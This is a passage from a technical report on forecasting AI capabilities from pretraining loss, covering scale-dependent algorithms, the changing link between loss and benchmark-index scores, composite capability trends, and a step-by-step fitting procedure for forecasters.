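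If the saving grows smoothly between those points, it is proportional to C^0.11, and the exponent rises from 0.178 to 0.198. Over a hundredfold increase in compute, the higher exponent would lower the reducible loss by a further 9%. That is about ten times the effect of the difference between STEM and humanities, and in the opposite direction.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports a 2025 paper's thesis that a handful of scale-dependent algorithms account for the vast majority of apparent progress in pretraining loss per unit of compute. If that is right, small experiments will often miss the most important improvements, because those improvements help only slightly, or even hurt, at small scale.

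A company's measured gain in efficiency also depends on how much compute it uses for the comparison. In another of Davidson's illustrations, a 2026 model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations performs as well as the 2025 recipe would with 10^26, so the gain is about threefold. With only 10^25 operations, the 2026 recipe performs as well as the 2025 recipe would with 2.5 × 10^25, so the gain is 2.5-fold. The threefold figure suits a forecast in which compute keeps growing, and the 2.5-fold figure suits one in which it doesn't.

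Training recipes may also improve in bursts. Lorica notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Forecasters can't predict the timing or size of such a burst from a scaling exponent.

### When the link from loss to capability changes

An accurate loss forecast can still lead to a wrong capability forecast. The figures below are for OpenAI models, as reported by 机器之心. Loss is measured on text from OpenAI's codebase, and capability is measured with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks.

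| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A forecaster might estimate the link between loss and score from GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would change the score by less than a point, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, mostly because of reinforcement learning.

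The same forecaster could then start from o3 and predict GPT-6.2 Astra. The loss fell by 0.141, which at the same rate would add 50 points and give a score of 199. That forecast was 23 points too high, whereas the first was about 21 points too low. A rate based on two models is crude, but errors in opposite directions suggest that a single correction for reinforcement learning wouldn't fix both forecasts.

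Anthropic's internal models gained 10.5 points on this index between August and November 2026. At that pace, an error of about 20 points equals about half a year of progress.

Anthropic's earlier models show the same thing on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5. In 2026 the relationship between loss and capability changed in the other direction at OpenAI. According to 机器之心, METR found that the loss began to fall 4 to 10 times as fast, while the ECI didn't speed up nearly as much. Anyone who converted loss to capability at the old rate would have overestimated capability.

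The link may become even less reliable if regulators or developers use the loss as a limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes the loss as a shared measure of progress and a basis for common safety standards. Kaplan replies that developers could easily raise the measured loss, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or by adding other training objectives. The finished product would be just as capable, so the published loss figures would understate progress.

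Differences in tokenization also complicate comparisons between companies. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token without improving the predictions. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes would remove this difference, though the companies would still need to use the same test text.

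### Composite trends over time

Forecasters can respond to all these difficulties by ignoring the components and extrapolating a composite measure of capability over time. Ho and colleagues estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale, which lets them compare models with no benchmarks in common. The method doesn't assume that capability follows any particular curve in time or compute. Forecasters can then look for a regular trend in the estimates.

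Such a trend can stay regular even as the techniques behind it change. Suppose each new technique adds an S-shaped gain that grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off. If techniques of similar value arrive at a steady rate, their combined gain rises in nearly a straight line. That line may then be a better guide for forecasts than the exponent of any one recipe, because it already includes the usual rate of invention. But it will continue only as long as new techniques keep arriving, which the past trend doesn't guarantee.

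The evidence that capability trends are regular is fairly good, with some large exceptions. nostalgebraist (2026) observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the ECI of the best available models rose at a roughly constant rate before mid-2024 and about twice as fast afterwards. The time horizon for software tasks also began to grow faster, with its doubling time falling from seven months to about four, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

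The change in the ECI trend came from one company. OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, and took over the frontier. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025, and its models then caught up. The industry frontier is a maximum over companies, so whichever company is ahead determines its slope. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same jump from reinforcement learning, arriving later. If so, a forecaster shouldn't count the two accelerations as evidence that progress keeps accelerating.

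Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell seven times faster, which raises a similar question. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

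The choice of explanation makes a big difference to forecasts. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November 2026. The table shows how long the remaining 0.032 would take at three different rates:

| Rate at which the loss falls | Per year | Time to reach 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change in early 2026 | 0.022 | About 17 months |
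| Average from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.057 | About 7 months |
| Since the change | 0.156 | About 2.5 months |

If gw is right, the average is probably the best guide, because a company can catch up only once. If AI is now speeding up research, even the fastest rate could be too slow. Part of the change may also be an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but reports that Toby Ord has raised the concern, that OpenAI changed its tokenizer during the period, and that the company admits its test set is small. Pachocki says he doesn't know which capabilities will appear in that range, so even with a perfect forecast of the date, we would know little about what the model could do.

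A composite index can also hide differences between skills. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) compares how well a single index and several factors predict a benchmark left out of the fit. For economic benchmarks, this test gives a different result from tests based on the structure of the scores, so a single index may be adequate for one purpose and misleading for another.

The differences could matter for forecasts of AI research. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. In another test, models proposed the next step at 129 points where a human researcher had taken a detour. A Claude model acting as judge preferred the proposals of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time and those of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time.

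These two measures have different units, so they can't show which skill is improving faster. The second test also uses only moments when the human choice left room for improvement. But Anthropic still sees large gaps in how well its models choose goals, and says this kind of judgment might not improve with more compute and data. If a project needs both skills, the weaker one could limit progress while the average keeps rising. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely, because every capability it can measure has followed the same upward curve so far, with no visible bend.

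Some forecasts extrapolate the trend in a composite measure of capability, then predict each benchmark score from that measure. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicts a model's rating from its release date, then predicts its benchmark scores from the rating. The ratings come from a public contest in which people compare chatbot answers. This method doesn't use compute or loss, but it still depends on the relationship between ratings and benchmark scores, which can change, as the relationship between loss and capability did.

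### A procedure for forecasters

A forecaster who has loss curves from several model sizes can limit these errors as follows.

1. Choose the components and their evaluation weights before fitting anything. Code, mathematics, and general text are reasonable choices if the forecast is about those kinds of work. Grouping the data by their observed slopes makes the components look more different than they are, because some of the differences are noise. Use bytes instead of tokens if the models have different tokenizers.

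2. Estimate a floor for each component separately from its exponent. Fit the exponent to differences in loss between runs, then repeat the fit with a range of plausible floors and report how much the forecast changes. If it changes a lot, the data don't determine the exponent well enough for a distant forecast.

3. Report the local exponent at the largest scale, together with its drift per decade and the uncertainty in both. For example, a drift of 0.001 ± 0.005 over two decades fitted and two forecast means that the true reducible loss could be anywhere from 4% below a straight-line forecast to 6% above it. In that case the data can't even show which way the curve bends, and a correction for mixtures would be false precision.

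4. Vary the weights to match different uses of the forecast. If doubling the weight on code hardly changes the result, the choice of test text is unimportant. If it changes the result substantially, publish a forecast for each component instead of one for the average.

5. Hold out the largest models, not a random sample. Fit one curve to the total and separate curves to the components, and see which predicts the held-out losses better. Repeat this with different cutoffs to find out how fast the error grows with distance. If the results also determine which formula to use, keep a second group of large models for the final test.

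6. Add changes in the recipe and in the link to capability as separate estimates, each with its own range. State whether compute is supposed to grow, because the same technique can be worth more at a larger scale. When a forecast covers several years, try at least a threefold and a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency before spending time on small differences between exponents.
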